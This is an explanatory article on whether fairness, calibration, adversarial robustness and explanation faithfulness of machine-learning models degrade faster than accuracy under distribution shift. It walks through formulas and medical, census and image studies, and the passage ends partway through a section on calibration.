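# Do fairness, calibration, robustness and explanations fail before accuracy when data change?

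## What are secondary properties, and what does it mean for one to decay faster than accuracy?

A machine-learning model usually has one main job, its primary task, such as recognising a disease in an image or predicting whether a borrower will repay a loan. Developers mostly measure how well it does this task by accuracy, the share of answers that are right, or by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. The people who build, buy or regulate the model often also have requirements for how it does the task, and these are its secondary properties. They may want its error rates to be similar for men and women, its stated confidence to match how often it is right, its answers to stay correct when someone deliberately tampers with the input, or its explanations to reflect how it reached an output.

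Developers tend to check secondary properties before release, on data much like the training data. After release the data change, and accuracy often falls. A secondary property may worsen too, perhaps sooner or more than accuracy does. A model could then still give mostly right answers after becoming unfair or overconfident, and anyone monitoring only accuracy would miss the problem. A similar question arises for large language models, which developers train to be honest and to refuse harmful requests as well as to be skilled.

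### Training data and distribution shift

Suppose a hospital wants software that spots pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its developers collect thousands of old X-rays, each with the diagnosis that doctors recorded (the label). They build a model, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the labels. The developers hold some X-rays back for tuning and for a final test. All of these images are source data. The X-rays that the model receives later, in another hospital or another year, are target data.

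A high score on the held-back images is good evidence about new images only if both sets come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of images and diagnoses in the same proportions. Distribution shift is any difference between the two distributions. If X is the image and Y is the diagnosis, the joint probability P(X, Y) is the probability of meeting a given pair. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives formulas for four kinds of shift, each of which changes one part of this joint probability and leaves the rest the same.

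In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of each label given the input, P(Y | X), stays the same. For example, a second hospital might take more of its X-rays at the bedside with a portable machine, so that tilted and blurred images become common, while the probability of pneumonia given a particular image stays the same.

In label shift, the outcome rates P(Y) change while P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs for each outcome, stays the same. For example, in a bad winter pneumonia might rise from 10% to 25% of the patients who come for an X-ray, while the disease looks the same on film. The model's probabilities then become wrong. By Bayes' rule, the odds of pneumonia triple for every image, so an X-ray that deserved a probability of 50% in summer deserves 75% in winter.

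The relative sizes of groups can change. For example, 60% of patients at a hospital in a retirement town might be over 65, compared with 20% at the source hospital. In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) describe the data as a mixture of groups d, each with its own distribution P<sub>d</sub> and a weight q<sub>d</sub>. In a subpopulation shift, only the weights change. This can change overall accuracy even when accuracy within each group stays the same. If the model is right on 94% of younger patients and 74% of older ones at both hospitals, its overall accuracy is 90% at the source hospital and 82% in the retirement town. Koh and colleagues distinguish this from the harder case in which the target data come from a group absent from training, such as a hospital that contributed no images.

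Finally, the relation between inputs and outcomes can change, which is called concept shift. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case that fits the example. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. The same X-ray could therefore carry one label in February and another in May. A model trained on the February labels keeps reproducing them.

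Real shifts usually combine several changes. A new hospital may have different machines, older patients and more disease at once, and Butler and colleagues consider such mixtures more common than not in healthcare. They also point out that a statistical description of a shift can hide its cause. In their invented example, a model for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, fails at a second hospital. The investigators first try giving some patients from the first hospital more weight so that its data match the second hospital's. This does little because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the measurements need to be recalibrated.

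### Four properties and how developers install them

One can write a secondary property as a condition on the primary task. Among all possible models f, the developers look for the one that solves

$$\min_f \; L_{\text{source}}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_{\text{source}}(f) \le \varepsilon,$$

where L is the loss, g measures how badly the model violates the condition and ε is the violation they will tolerate. Both L and g refer to source data. The solution comes with no promise about either quantity on target data, and the two may respond to a shift quite differently.

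Fairness fits this form most literally. Let Ŷ = 1 mean that the model flags a patient for treatment, and let A be the patient's group, here an age band. The demographic parity gap, in the version that Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, use, is the difference between the groups with the highest and the lowest rate of positive decisions:

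$$\max_a P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a) \; - \; \min_a P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a).$$

If the model flags 30% of older patients and 18% of younger ones, the gap is 12 points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that this measure can penalise a perfect model: if older patients really do get pneumonia more often, flagging exactly the sick ones produces a gap. Their alternative, equalized odds, compares only people with the same true outcome. The corresponding gap is

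$$\max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \Big[ \max_a P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a, Y = y) - \min_a P(\hat Y = 1 \mid A = a, Y = y) \Big].$$

Suppose the model catches 90% of pneumonia cases among the young and 80% among the old, and wrongly flags 5% and 8% of the healthy. The differences are 10 and 3 percentage points, and the equalized odds gap is the larger of the two. A perfectly accurate model has a gap of zero, but so does a useless one that flags everybody. Developers can reduce the gap during training, by adding a penalty for it to the loss, or afterwards. Hardt and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and choose a separate cut-off score for each group, sometimes with an element of chance, so that the error rates match with as little loss of accuracy as possible. Choosing those cut-offs requires knowing how scores, groups and true outcomes are related, which developers can learn before release only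 from source data.

Calibration is a condition on the probabilities that accompany the answers. It places no demand on the answers themselves. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it, out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 about 80 should be correct, and likewise at every other level. To measure the departure from this ideal they sort n predictions into M bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy there, and average the differences in proportion to the number of predictions n<sub>m</sub> in each bin:

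$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n} \, \big| \mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m \big|.$$

Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90%, while the other 400 have an average confidence and accuracy of 70%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0% = 3%. A low ECE does not make a model useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues note in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) that a model is perfectly calibrated if it predicts the overall frequency of each outcome for every input. Those predictions would not help a doctor assess a particular patient.

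Developers usually calibrate a model by adjusting it after training. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw scores by a single positive number, chosen to fit a held-out part of the source data. A raw score of 2 in favour of pneumonia corresponds to a confidence of 88%, and halving the score lowers the confidence to 73%. The diagnosis stays the same because dividing every score by the same positive number cannot change which is highest. Accuracy therefore does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Guo and colleagues state that all the adjustments they compare assume that the training, tuning and test data come from the same distribution.

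Resistance to attack asks the model to be right about an input and also about everything close to it. An attacker who can alter an image slightly, by an amount too small for a doctor to notice, can often find an alteration that flips a model's answer. Robust accuracy counts only the inputs for which no permitted alteration succeeds. In the definition of Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of attack-resistant image classifiers, Δ is the set of permitted changes δ, and over n test images

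$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \ \text{ for every } \delta \in \Delta \,\big].$$

A common choice of Δ lets every pixel change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. Leaving the image untouched is also permitted, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Nobody can check every δ for a model of realistic size. Testers run the best attacks they have and count the survivors, which gives an upper bound: a stronger attack might bring the figure down. Developers install this property in the training loss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) sets the method out as a contest of two nested steps,

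$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \, \text{loss}\big(f(x + \delta), y\big) \Big],$$

in which the inner step finds the most damaging alteration of each training image and the outer step adjusts the model to withstand it. Every image in the process is a source image, altered or not.

Unlike the other secondary properties, faithfulness is a relation between a model and an explanation of it. An X-ray diagnosis, for example, is typically explained with a heat map meant to show which regions most influenced the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect the model's actual reasoning. A heat map that highlights the inflamed lung is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model relied on a marker in the corner of the film. A wrong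 diagnosis can also have an entirely faithful explanation, so accuracy and faithfulness have no necessary connection.

There is no agreed formula for faithfulness. Two popular measures use the probability the model assigns to its original answer. Sufficiency is the drop in that probability when testers keep only the highlighted parts of the input, and a small drop is good. Comprehensiveness is the drop when they delete those parts, and a large drop is good. The two can conflict. Suppose both lungs show clear pneumonia and the heat map marks only the left. Keeping only the left lung barely lowers the probability, so sufficiency is good. Deleting it also barely lowers the probability, because the right lung is enough for the diagnosis, so comprehensiveness is poor. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that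 these measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order, and concludes that the choice between them must be justified by the setting in which people will use the explanation. When the explanation is itself a simple model, such as a short list of rules, a separate measure called fidelity is the share of cases in which the rules give the same answer as the original model.

Most developers train a model for accuracy and add an explanation method afterwards, with no term in the loss that rewards explanations for being faithful to the model. Some build models meant to be interpretable from the start, though Jacovi and Goldberg treat that interpretability as a claim that still needs testing.

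### Four ways to compare losses

Saying that a property decays faster than accuracy requires comparing losses on two different scales, and there is more than one way to compare them.

Points lost is the score on source data minus the score on target data. Share retained is the target score divided by the source score. *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally-Robust Models* (2022) uses a ratio of this type to measure how well image classifiers withstand shift. Both measures are easy to compute from a single model, but neither accounts for the fact that the secondary property may depend on accuracy.

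Excess decay is meant to remove that dependence. It is the worsening of a secondary property beyond what the loss of accuracy alone would force. For example, robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy, so if accuracy falls to 40%, a robust accuracy of 50% must fall by at least 10 points, and only a further drop counts as excess. Where arithmetic forces no decline, the change can still be compared with what usually happens. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, make this comparison for accuracy itself. They imagine one model that goes from 80% to 75% under a shift and another that goes from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the target data but has lost almost three times as many points. They fit a curve β to the results of many ordinary models to predict target accuracy from source accuracy. A model's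 "effective robustness" is its actual target accuracy minus this prediction, acc<sub>target</sub> − β(acc<sub>source</sub>). An analogous curve for a secondary property would show the fairness gap or ECE that normally accompanies a given loss of accuracy.

Predictability across shift describes a collection of models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, train many models on the same source data, test each on source and target data, and plot one score against the other, stretching both axes so that scores near 0% and 100% do not bunch up. They then fit a straight line and report R², the share of the variation in target scores that the line accounts for. An R² near 1 means that the model that did best on source data will very probably do best on target data. R² has little to do with the size of the drop. If every model lost 30 points, which is a severe drop, source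 scores would still predict target scores perfectly.

Different ways of measuring decay can give very different results. In an invented example, the pneumonia model moves to a new hospital, where its accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and its ECE rises from 2% to 8%.

| Yardstick | Accuracy | Calibration | Which decayed faster? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points lost | 10 points | 6 points | Accuracy |
| Share retained, with 100% − ECE as the calibration score | 80/90 = 89% | 92/98 = 94% | Accuracy |
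| Target error divided by source error | 20/10 = 2 | 8/2 = 4 | Calibration |
| Excess decay, if the accuracy loss forces no rise in ECE | baseline | 6 points worse | Calibration |
| Excess decay, against a model whose confidence stays at 92% | baseline | at least 4 points better | Accuracy |
| Predictability across shift | needs many models | needs many models | No verdict |

The ratios differ because one is based on successes and the other on errors. Dividing by a starting value close to zero can make almost any property look fragile. Calibration error starts at only 2%, so a modest rise multiplies it several times, and a gap that developers have tuned to zero can only grow.

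The two versions of excess decay disagree because they use different baselines. Logically, the loss of accuracy forces no miscalibration, since the model's confidence could have fallen by ten points along with its accuracy and left the ECE at 2%. By that baseline, the whole rise of 6 points is excess. But suppose the model was slightly overconfident at the first hospital, with an average confidence of 92%. ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy, so if confidence had stayed at 92% while accuracy dropped to 80%, the ECE would have been at least 12%. The actual ECE of 8% means that confidence fell by at least 4 points, but not by enough to keep the ECE at 2%. Whether calibration failed or partly held depends on the baseline, so a study that reports excess decay has to state which one it uses.

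A larger change on a different scale is therefore weak evidence that secondary properties fail first. A better test is whether, when a shift lowers a model's accuracy, the secondary property gets worse by more than the accuracy loss makes unavoidable, and whether source scores predict its target value less well than they predict target accuracy. This requires measuring accuracy and the secondary property on the same models and the same pairs of source and target data. The result for one kind of shift may not hold for another. In the retirement town, the pneumonia model lost 8 points of accuracy, but its equalized odds gap between the two age groups did not change, because its behaviour within each group stayed the same.

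## Does a model that is fair on one population stay fair on another?

A model that is fair on one population is often not fair on another, though this depends on the shift, the groups and the measure of fairness. In the retirement-town example, the equalized odds gap stayed the same because the model worked as well as before within each age group. But a real change of population usually affects how well a model works for each group, and seldom by the same amount. Most of the evidence comes from medicine and US census data.

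### When a shift hurts some groups more than others

Schrouff and colleagues tested a model that identifies skin conditions from one to six photographs and the patient's age and sex. It ranks 26 common conditions plus a category for everything else. They trained it on 12,024 adult cases from a US service that diagnoses patients remotely, then tested it on 1,924 other cases from that service and 1,843 cases from Colombia. They counted an answer as right if the correct condition was among the model's top three. They trained the model ten times from different random starting points and averaged the results to reduce the effect of chance.

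| Age group | Accuracy, US | Accuracy, Colombia | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 88.51% | 81.85% | 6.66 |
| 30–44 | 88.38% | 80.21% | 8.17 |
| 45–64 | 88.89% | 74.68% | 14.21 |
| 65–89 | 87.84% | 68.98% | 18.86 |
| All adults | 88.52% | 76.87% | 11.65 |

The model looked fair on the US data, where accuracy differed by only 1.05 points between the age groups with the highest and lowest accuracy. In Colombia the gap was 12.86 points, and overall accuracy was lower too. The published accuracy for Colombia is 79.35%, but it includes 544 children, who were absent from the US data and for whom the model was more accurate than for any adult group. The table gives 76.87%, which is the average for adults alone, weighted by the size of each age group.

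Among adults, accuracy fell by 11.65 points and the age gap grew by 11.81, so accuracy and fairness worsened by about the same number of points. But the gap could have stayed at 1.05 points despite the loss of accuracy, if every age group had lost the same 11.65 points. The whole widening therefore counts as excess decay in fairness.

The same models on the same patients became less fair in some respects, but not by sex or skin type. The gap between women and men was 1.17 points in the US and 0.83 in Colombia, where men were slightly ahead. The largest gap between skin types fell from 6 to 5.5 points, although there were few patients with the darkest skin. A fairness check that covered only sex and skin type would therefore have missed the problem.

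Some of the age gap may come from harder cases. The Colombian patients were older than the US patients, and the mix of diseases differed even among patients of the same age and sex. Among women over 65, for example, eczema and psoriasis were more common in the US, and actinic keratosis, a sun-damage lesion, was more common in Colombia. Schrouff and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because the relation between age and accuracy also changed within single conditions, though they had few patients for that comparison. In a test on 21,661 cases from skin cancer clinics in Australia and New Zealand, overall accuracy was 70.87% and the age gap was about 21 points. Accuracy fell by one point for patients under 30 and by almost 22 points for those over 65.

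Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, give a formula that splits a gap on target data into its parts. Written for error rates, with e for the error rate of a group, S for source data and T for target data, it is

$$e_1^{T}-e_2^{T} \;=\; \underbrace{(e_1^{S}-e_2^{S})}_{\text{source gap}} \;+\; \underbrace{(e_1^{T}-e_1^{S})}_{\text{rise for group 1}} \;-\; \underbrace{(e_2^{T}-e_2^{S})}_{\text{rise for group 2}}.$$

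This is simple algebra and holds for any model. Developers who work only with source data can measure and reduce the source gap, but they cannot measure the two rises.

Yang and colleagues apply the formula to a model they trained on chest X-rays from Stanford to recognise patients with no disease. A false positive here is an ill patient whom the model declares healthy, which could delay treatment. At Stanford, the false-positive rates for women and men differed by only 0.1 points. On X-rays from a Boston hospital, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men. These unequal rises accounted for almost all of the resulting 3.2-point gap. Across the other diseases and groups they examined, the unequal effect of the shift was also a significant part of the gap on target data.

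### Gaps that widen while accuracy holds

Fairness can also worsen when accuracy does not fall. In a second experiment, Schrouff and colleagues predicted whether a patient would stay in intensive care for more than three days, using records from the first 24 hours. They trained the model on patients from the general medical, surgical and trauma units of one hospital system and tested it on 10,442 patients from its two cardiac units. Accuracy rose slightly, from 78.6% to 79.7%, but the gap between men and women grew from about 1 point to 2.7, because accuracy rose by 1.5 points for men and only 0.2 for women.

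The age gap stayed at about 7 points, but the order of the groups changed, which someone tracking only the size of the gap would have missed. In the general units, accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was well below that for the younger groups. In the cardiac units, it rose by more than 4 points and passed that for the youngest patients. People over 65 were the worst served in both places.

These changes are small and depend on the measure. The demographic parity gap between the sexes rose from 0.2 to 1.6 points, while the equalized odds gap showed no significant change for either sex or age. The experiment by Schrouff and colleagues shows that a gap can widen without a loss of accuracy, but on its own it is weak evidence of a serious failure.

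They then used data from only the general units to adjust the model's outputs until the error rates of the age groups matched. In those units, this repair cut the equalized odds gap almost to zero and the accuracy gap from 7 points to 0.8. In the cardiac units, it made the model less fair than leaving it alone. The equalized odds gap rose from 5 points to 16, and the accuracy gap reached 11.4. A similar repair for demographic parity did not help in the cardiac units, where the gap was 7.8 points with the repair and 6.6 without it, a difference within the margin of error.

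Census data offer a similar test on many more populations. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) built prediction tasks from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. In the main task, a model uses ten facts about a working person, such as age, education and occupation, to predict whether they earn more than $50,000. The researchers measured fairness by demographic parity, here the difference between White and Black people in how often the model predicts a high income.

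Ding and colleagues trained an ordinary model on 2018 data from the whole country. It had an accuracy of 81.7% and a parity gap of 17.7 points. Giving each group its own cut-off score reduced the gap to 0.3 points and accuracy to 79.2%. They then trained models in single states, with and without this adjustment, and tested each one in the other 49. Models that satisfied parity in one state often violated it in others. But accuracy also varied widely between states, and both accuracy and parity could get better or worse, so these results do not show that fairness fails before accuracy.

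When Ding and colleagues trained a model within each state and adjusted it for parity, the loss of accuracy also varied, from less than one point in some states to nearly five in others. A developer who measured the loss in one state would therefore have learned little about the loss in another.

### Does the fairest model at home stay the fairest?

A developer usually must choose among several candidate models using source data. Even if every candidate becomes less fair after a shift, the choice is still useful if the fairest candidate on that data is also the fairest on the new data. Yang and colleagues tested this predictability across shift with 3,456 models.

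The researchers trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from the Boston hospital, one for each combination of four tasks, four ways of grouping patients, six training methods, twelve settings of each method and three random starting points. The tasks were to recognise an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, a collapsed lung, or the absence of any finding. They grouped patients by age, by sex, by race, or by sex and race together. Some training methods aim only at accuracy, while others give more weight to neglected groups or remove information about group membership from the model's internal features. To test the models on other populations, the researchers merged five other X-ray collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

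They measured performance by AUROC and fairness by comparing how often a model failed to diagnose ill patients in two groups, which is one half of equalized odds. For each of the 16 combinations of task and grouping, they then computed R, the correlation between source and target scores across models. R ranges from −1 to 1, and its square is the R² that Miller and colleagues used for accuracy.

The correlation was high for AUROC in all 16 combinations, but for fairness it ranged from almost perfect to clearly negative. For detecting fluid around the lungs, with patients grouped by age, R was 0.98, so the fairness ranking of the models hardly changed. For collapsed lungs, with patients grouped by sex and race, R was −0.50, so models with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere. Five combinations had a negative correlation for fairness, and three had a positive one below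 0.5. In the other eight, source fairness was at least a moderately good guide to fairness elsewhere.

This is the most direct evidence that fairness transfers less reliably than performance, since it compares the two on the same models and shift. Part of the difference probably comes from noise. A fairness gap is the difference between two error rates, each measured on only some of the patients, so it is harder to estimate than a single score for everyone. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) shows how large this noise can be without any shift. In each of 10,000 runs, its experiment drew 1,000 people from a dataset of applicants for home-equity credit, trained a simple classifier, and compared the classifier's fairness on the sample with its fairness on the full dataset. The measured values varied strongly from sample to sample.

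Noise of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero but would not normally make it clearly negative. The correlation of −0.50 for collapsed lungs is also unlikely to be chance (P = 0.004). Noise is therefore a plausible explanation for some of the weak correlations, but a poor one for the reversals.

On the Boston data, ordinary models' rate of missing an enlarged heart differed by 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Several training methods closed this gap with little loss of AUROC. But the models that best combined fairness and AUROC in Boston were often no longer the best on the other collections. Choosing the models whose internal features contained the least information about a patient's group gave smaller fairness gaps on those collections, on average, than choosing the models that were fairest in Boston.

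Among models that predicted the absence of any finding, those with more equal error rates across groups also tended to have calibration errors that differed more between groups. The correlation between the error-rate gap and the calibration gap was −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex. This pattern was present on source data, before any shift. A developer who tunes one secondary property can therefore damage another without noticing.

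### A counterexample in census data

Ding and colleagues trained models on national census data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Over time, however, accuracy fell slightly while the parity gap between White and Black people stayed essentially constant.

This held for an ordinary model and for models that the researchers had made fairer by changing the training data, adding a constraint during training, or adjusting the cut-offs afterwards. They found the same pattern for equality of opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns people who actually earn more than $50,000. Parity was also stable when the models predicted health insurance, employment, commuting time or whether someone had recently moved, although accuracy fell for most of these tasks.

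This result is an exception to the claim that fairness fails first. The model with adjusted cut-offs started with a gap near zero and kept it there for four years, so a large initial gap with no room to grow cannot explain the result. However, the loss of accuracy was small, so the result offers little evidence about more severe changes.

Ding and colleagues do not explain why fairness was more stable over time than between states. The definition of demographic parity offers a partial explanation, because it depends on a model's predictions and not on whether they are right. Suppose that people's jobs, working hours and education stay much the same while wages rise, lifting more people above the fixed $50,000 threshold. A model trained in 2014 would make much the same predictions as before, so its parity gap would barely change even though more of its predictions would be wrong.

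Measurements on the same survey fit this account. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, scored how much each variable changed between datasets. Within states from 2014 to 2018, the score for income was 0.1 and the scores for all the model's inputs were below 0.01. Between states the pattern reversed, with scores of 0.255 for race and about 0.0001 for income. This suggests that parity should hold better over time than between states. It does not explain why equality of opportunity was also stable, since that measure depends on true incomes.

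Chen and colleagues also found limits to this stability when they trained simple linear models on single states in 2014, tested them on the same states in 2018 and compared women with men. In one case, the parity gap grew while accuracy fell. The two studies used different groups, models and areas, so both can be right. Together they suggest that fairness can outlast accuracy over a few years in national data, but may not in a particular state.

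### What theory can guarantee in advance

Chen and colleagues derive an upper bound that developers can use before releasing a model to see how unfair it could become. The developer supplies the model's fairness gap on source data and a limit on how much each group's data may change. The bound is the largest gap that any change within that limit could produce. It holds for any fixed model, however it was trained.

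Under covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. Let β<sub>g</sub> be the share of group g that the model flags on source data. For each kind of input x, let ω<sub>g</sub>(x) be its frequency within the group on target data divided by its frequency on source data. For two groups, the demographic parity gap Δ then satisfies

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \Delta_{\text{source}} + \sum_{g} \sqrt{\beta_g (1-\beta_g)\,\mathrm{Var}[\omega_g]}.$$

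The share of a group that the model flags goes up only if the inputs that become more common are also the ones it tends to flag. The change is therefore the covariance between ω<sub>g</sub> and the model's decision, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations, the square root in the formula. The bound adds the terms for both groups because, in the worst case, one group's flagged share rises while the other's falls.

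For example, suppose the pneumonia model flags 30% of younger and 30% of older patients, a gap of zero. At a new hospital, half of the kinds of X-ray in each group become 20% more common and the other half 20% less common. The variance of ω is then 0.04, and each group contributes √(0.3 × 0.7 × 0.04), or about 9 points, so the bound on the gap is about 18 points. At worst, this shift would raise the flagged share to 36% in one group and lower it to 24% in the other, a gap of 12 points. The bound is higher because it covers every shift with the same variance.

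Under label shift, the outcome rates change but the inputs for each outcome look the same. Let B<sub>g</sub> be the most that the outcome rate of group g may change. The bound for two groups is

$$\Delta_{\text{target}} \;\le\; \Delta_{\text{source}} + \sum_{g} B_g \,\big|\, \mathrm{TPR}_g - \mathrm{FPR}_g \,\big|,$$

where TPR is the share of true cases that the model flags and FPR the share of healthy people it flags by mistake. In the earlier example, these rates were 90% and 5% for younger patients and 80% and 8% for older ones. If the rate of pneumonia can change by up to 10 points in each group, the parity gap can grow by at most 8.5 + 7.2 = 15.7 points. It grows that much only if pneumonia becomes more common in one group and rarer in the other. If it rises by 10 points in both, the gap changes by only 1.3 points.

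A better model has a larger difference between TPR and FPR, which weakens the guarantee that its fairness will carry over. A model that flagged people at random would keep its parity gap under any label shift, because its decisions are unrelated to the outcome. Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and the guarantee.

The trade-off concerns demographic parity. Equalized odds do not change under this kind of shift, because the mix of inputs among the ill, and among the healthy, stays the same. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) extends the point to outcome rates that change separately within each group. It proves that some fairness measures carry over exactly, while the rest can drift even though the model stays the same. A developer who expects only such a shift could therefore choose a measure that carries over.

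All of these results depend on knowing the kind of shift, and the bounds also require a limit on its size. Chen and colleagues note that their bounds for covariate shift and label shift cannot simply be added together when both occur. Schrouff and colleagues found that both disease frequency and the images differed between the two countries in their skin data, so a developer could not have relied on the simple bounds. On census data, where the assumptions held only approximately, the bound for changes over time was too high but of the right order of magnitude. The parity bound for moves between states was useful only for some cut-offs.

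*From Fragile to Certified* proposes an audit that makes fewer assumptions about the kind of shift. It considers all distributions within a chosen distance of the available sample and reports the worst unfairness among them. On the credit data, this value was usually higher than the model's true unfairness, as a cautious estimate should be. Someone still has to choose the distance, and the audit does not cover larger shifts.

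### Repairing fairness for a new population

Training on more varied data does not always make a model fair on a new population. Schrouff and colleagues added the Australian skin images to the US training data and tested the new model in Colombia. The overall loss of accuracy was smaller than before, but the gap between age groups in the accuracy of the model's first guess was practically the same, at 11.4 points.

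An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, studied when training a model to be fair on source data is enough to keep it fair on target data. They trained models to recognise the shape of computer-drawn objects, using the object's colour in place of a person's race or sex. Models trained to be fair on source data stayed accurate and fair when both datasets contained small and large objects and only the proportions differed. They did poorly on both accuracy and fairness when the source data contained only small objects and the target data only large ones.

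For this harder case, An and colleagues propose a method that uses unlabelled target images. The model labels these images, and the method keeps only the labels assigned with high confidence. It then trains the model to give the same labels when the images are randomly altered, for example by cropping them or changing their colour. Repeating these steps gradually adapts the model to the new images. Without correction, the process favours groups on which the model is already confident, so An and colleagues give more weight to groups with few confident labels.

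They tested the method on photographs of faces, with one public collection as source data and another as target data. The models classified gender, and counted as fair if their error rates were equal across two racial groups.

| Training method | Equalized odds gap, source | Equalized odds gap, target | Accuracy, target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.8 points | 9.9 points | 74.5% |
| Fairness training on source data | 2.4 points | 9.8 points | 74.4% |
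| The same, plus self-labelled images | 2.2 points | 9.3 points | 83.9% |
| The same, with groups balanced | 2.6 points | 5.7 points | 85.5% |

Fairness training on source data halved the gap on that data but barely reduced it on the new faces. Adding self-labelled images raised target accuracy by more than nine points but left the gap above nine points. Only balancing the groups reduced it substantially. At least in this experiment, improving accuracy and improving fairness were separate problems. Even in the best result, the gap on the new faces was larger than the gap ordinary training had produced on the source faces. *Face4FairShifts* (2025) now makes harder tests possible with a large collection of face images whose domains differ more from one another than those in earlier face datasets.

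Another option is to generate training images for groups that are rare in the source data. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator on medical images, with the diagnosis and sometimes the patient's sex or another attribute as inputs. They then used it to generate images in which, for instance, men and women were equally common but each disease kept its original frequency. They trained a diagnostic model on both the real and the generated images.

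The source data were chest X-rays from Stanford, and the target data were a collection from the US National Institutes of Health. The generated images raised the average AUROC on target data by 5.2% relative to the baseline and reduced the gap in AUROC between the sexes by 44.6%. The generator had seen no images from the target collection.

The gains were larger for skin images, in a deliberately difficult test by Ktena and colleagues. They kept at most 100 training images from the less common sex and tested the model on Australian patients. Compared with the baseline, the share of dangerous conditions that the model detected rose by 63.5%, and the gap between the sexes became 7.5 times smaller. Here the generator had also trained on unlabelled images from the target population, so the result does not apply to a hospital the developers know nothing about. The sex that was rare in the training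 data was the majority in the Australian data, so the repair had unusual room to help.

In the same skin tests, a combination of standard image alterations, which developers often use to make models more robust, improved diagnosis but widened the gap between the sexes. Ktena and colleagues warn that generated images can also do harm, because a generator trained on few examples of a disease in some group may draw it wrongly, and the diagnostic model will then learn the mistake. Developers also need group labels to check whether a repair has worked. The National Institutes of Health collection does not record race, so Ktena and colleagues could measure the change in the race gap only on source data, where the gap fell by 31.7%.

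## Does a model's stated confidence stay reliable when the data change?

A model's stated confidence usually becomes less reliable when the data change. Most image classifiers become overconfident because their accuracy falls more than their confidence does. But their calibration error often rises by fewer points than their accuracy falls, and some newer models stay fairly well calibrated even under severe shifts. Unlike a fairness gap, calibration has a direct arithmetical link to the primary task, because it compares confidence with accuracy.

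### How temperature scaling works

Temperature scaling, as explained earlier, divides all of a model's raw scores by one positive number. This number T, the temperature, is applied before the model turns its raw score z<sub>k</sub> for each possible answer k into a probability:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence. Suppose an X-ray model gives a raw score of 4 to pneumonia, 2 to heart failure and 0 to healthy lungs. Its diagnosis is pneumonia at every T, but its confidence falls as T grows. With T = 1, which leaves the scores unchanged, its confidence is 87%. With T = 2 it is 67%, and at larger T it approaches one third, the chance that a blind guess among three answers is right.

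Developers choose the value of T that makes the true labels of the held-out source images most probable overall, then use the same T for every later input.

Guo and colleagues suggest that many neural networks need a T above 1 because, once a network classifies almost all its training images correctly, it can reduce its loss further by becoming more confident. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities for those images became worse.

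The correction works well on source data. It reduced ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, and from 5.5% to 1.9% for a 152-layer network on ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. A more flexible method with thousands of adjustable numbers raised the CIFAR-100 network's ECE to 25.5% because it fitted the small held-out set too closely.

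But T corrects only a model's overconfidence on source data. A model that is more overconfident on target data needs a larger T there, and developers seldom have the target labels to compute it.

### How much does a loss of accuracy explain?

As noted earlier, ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and overall accuracy. The reason is that the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values:

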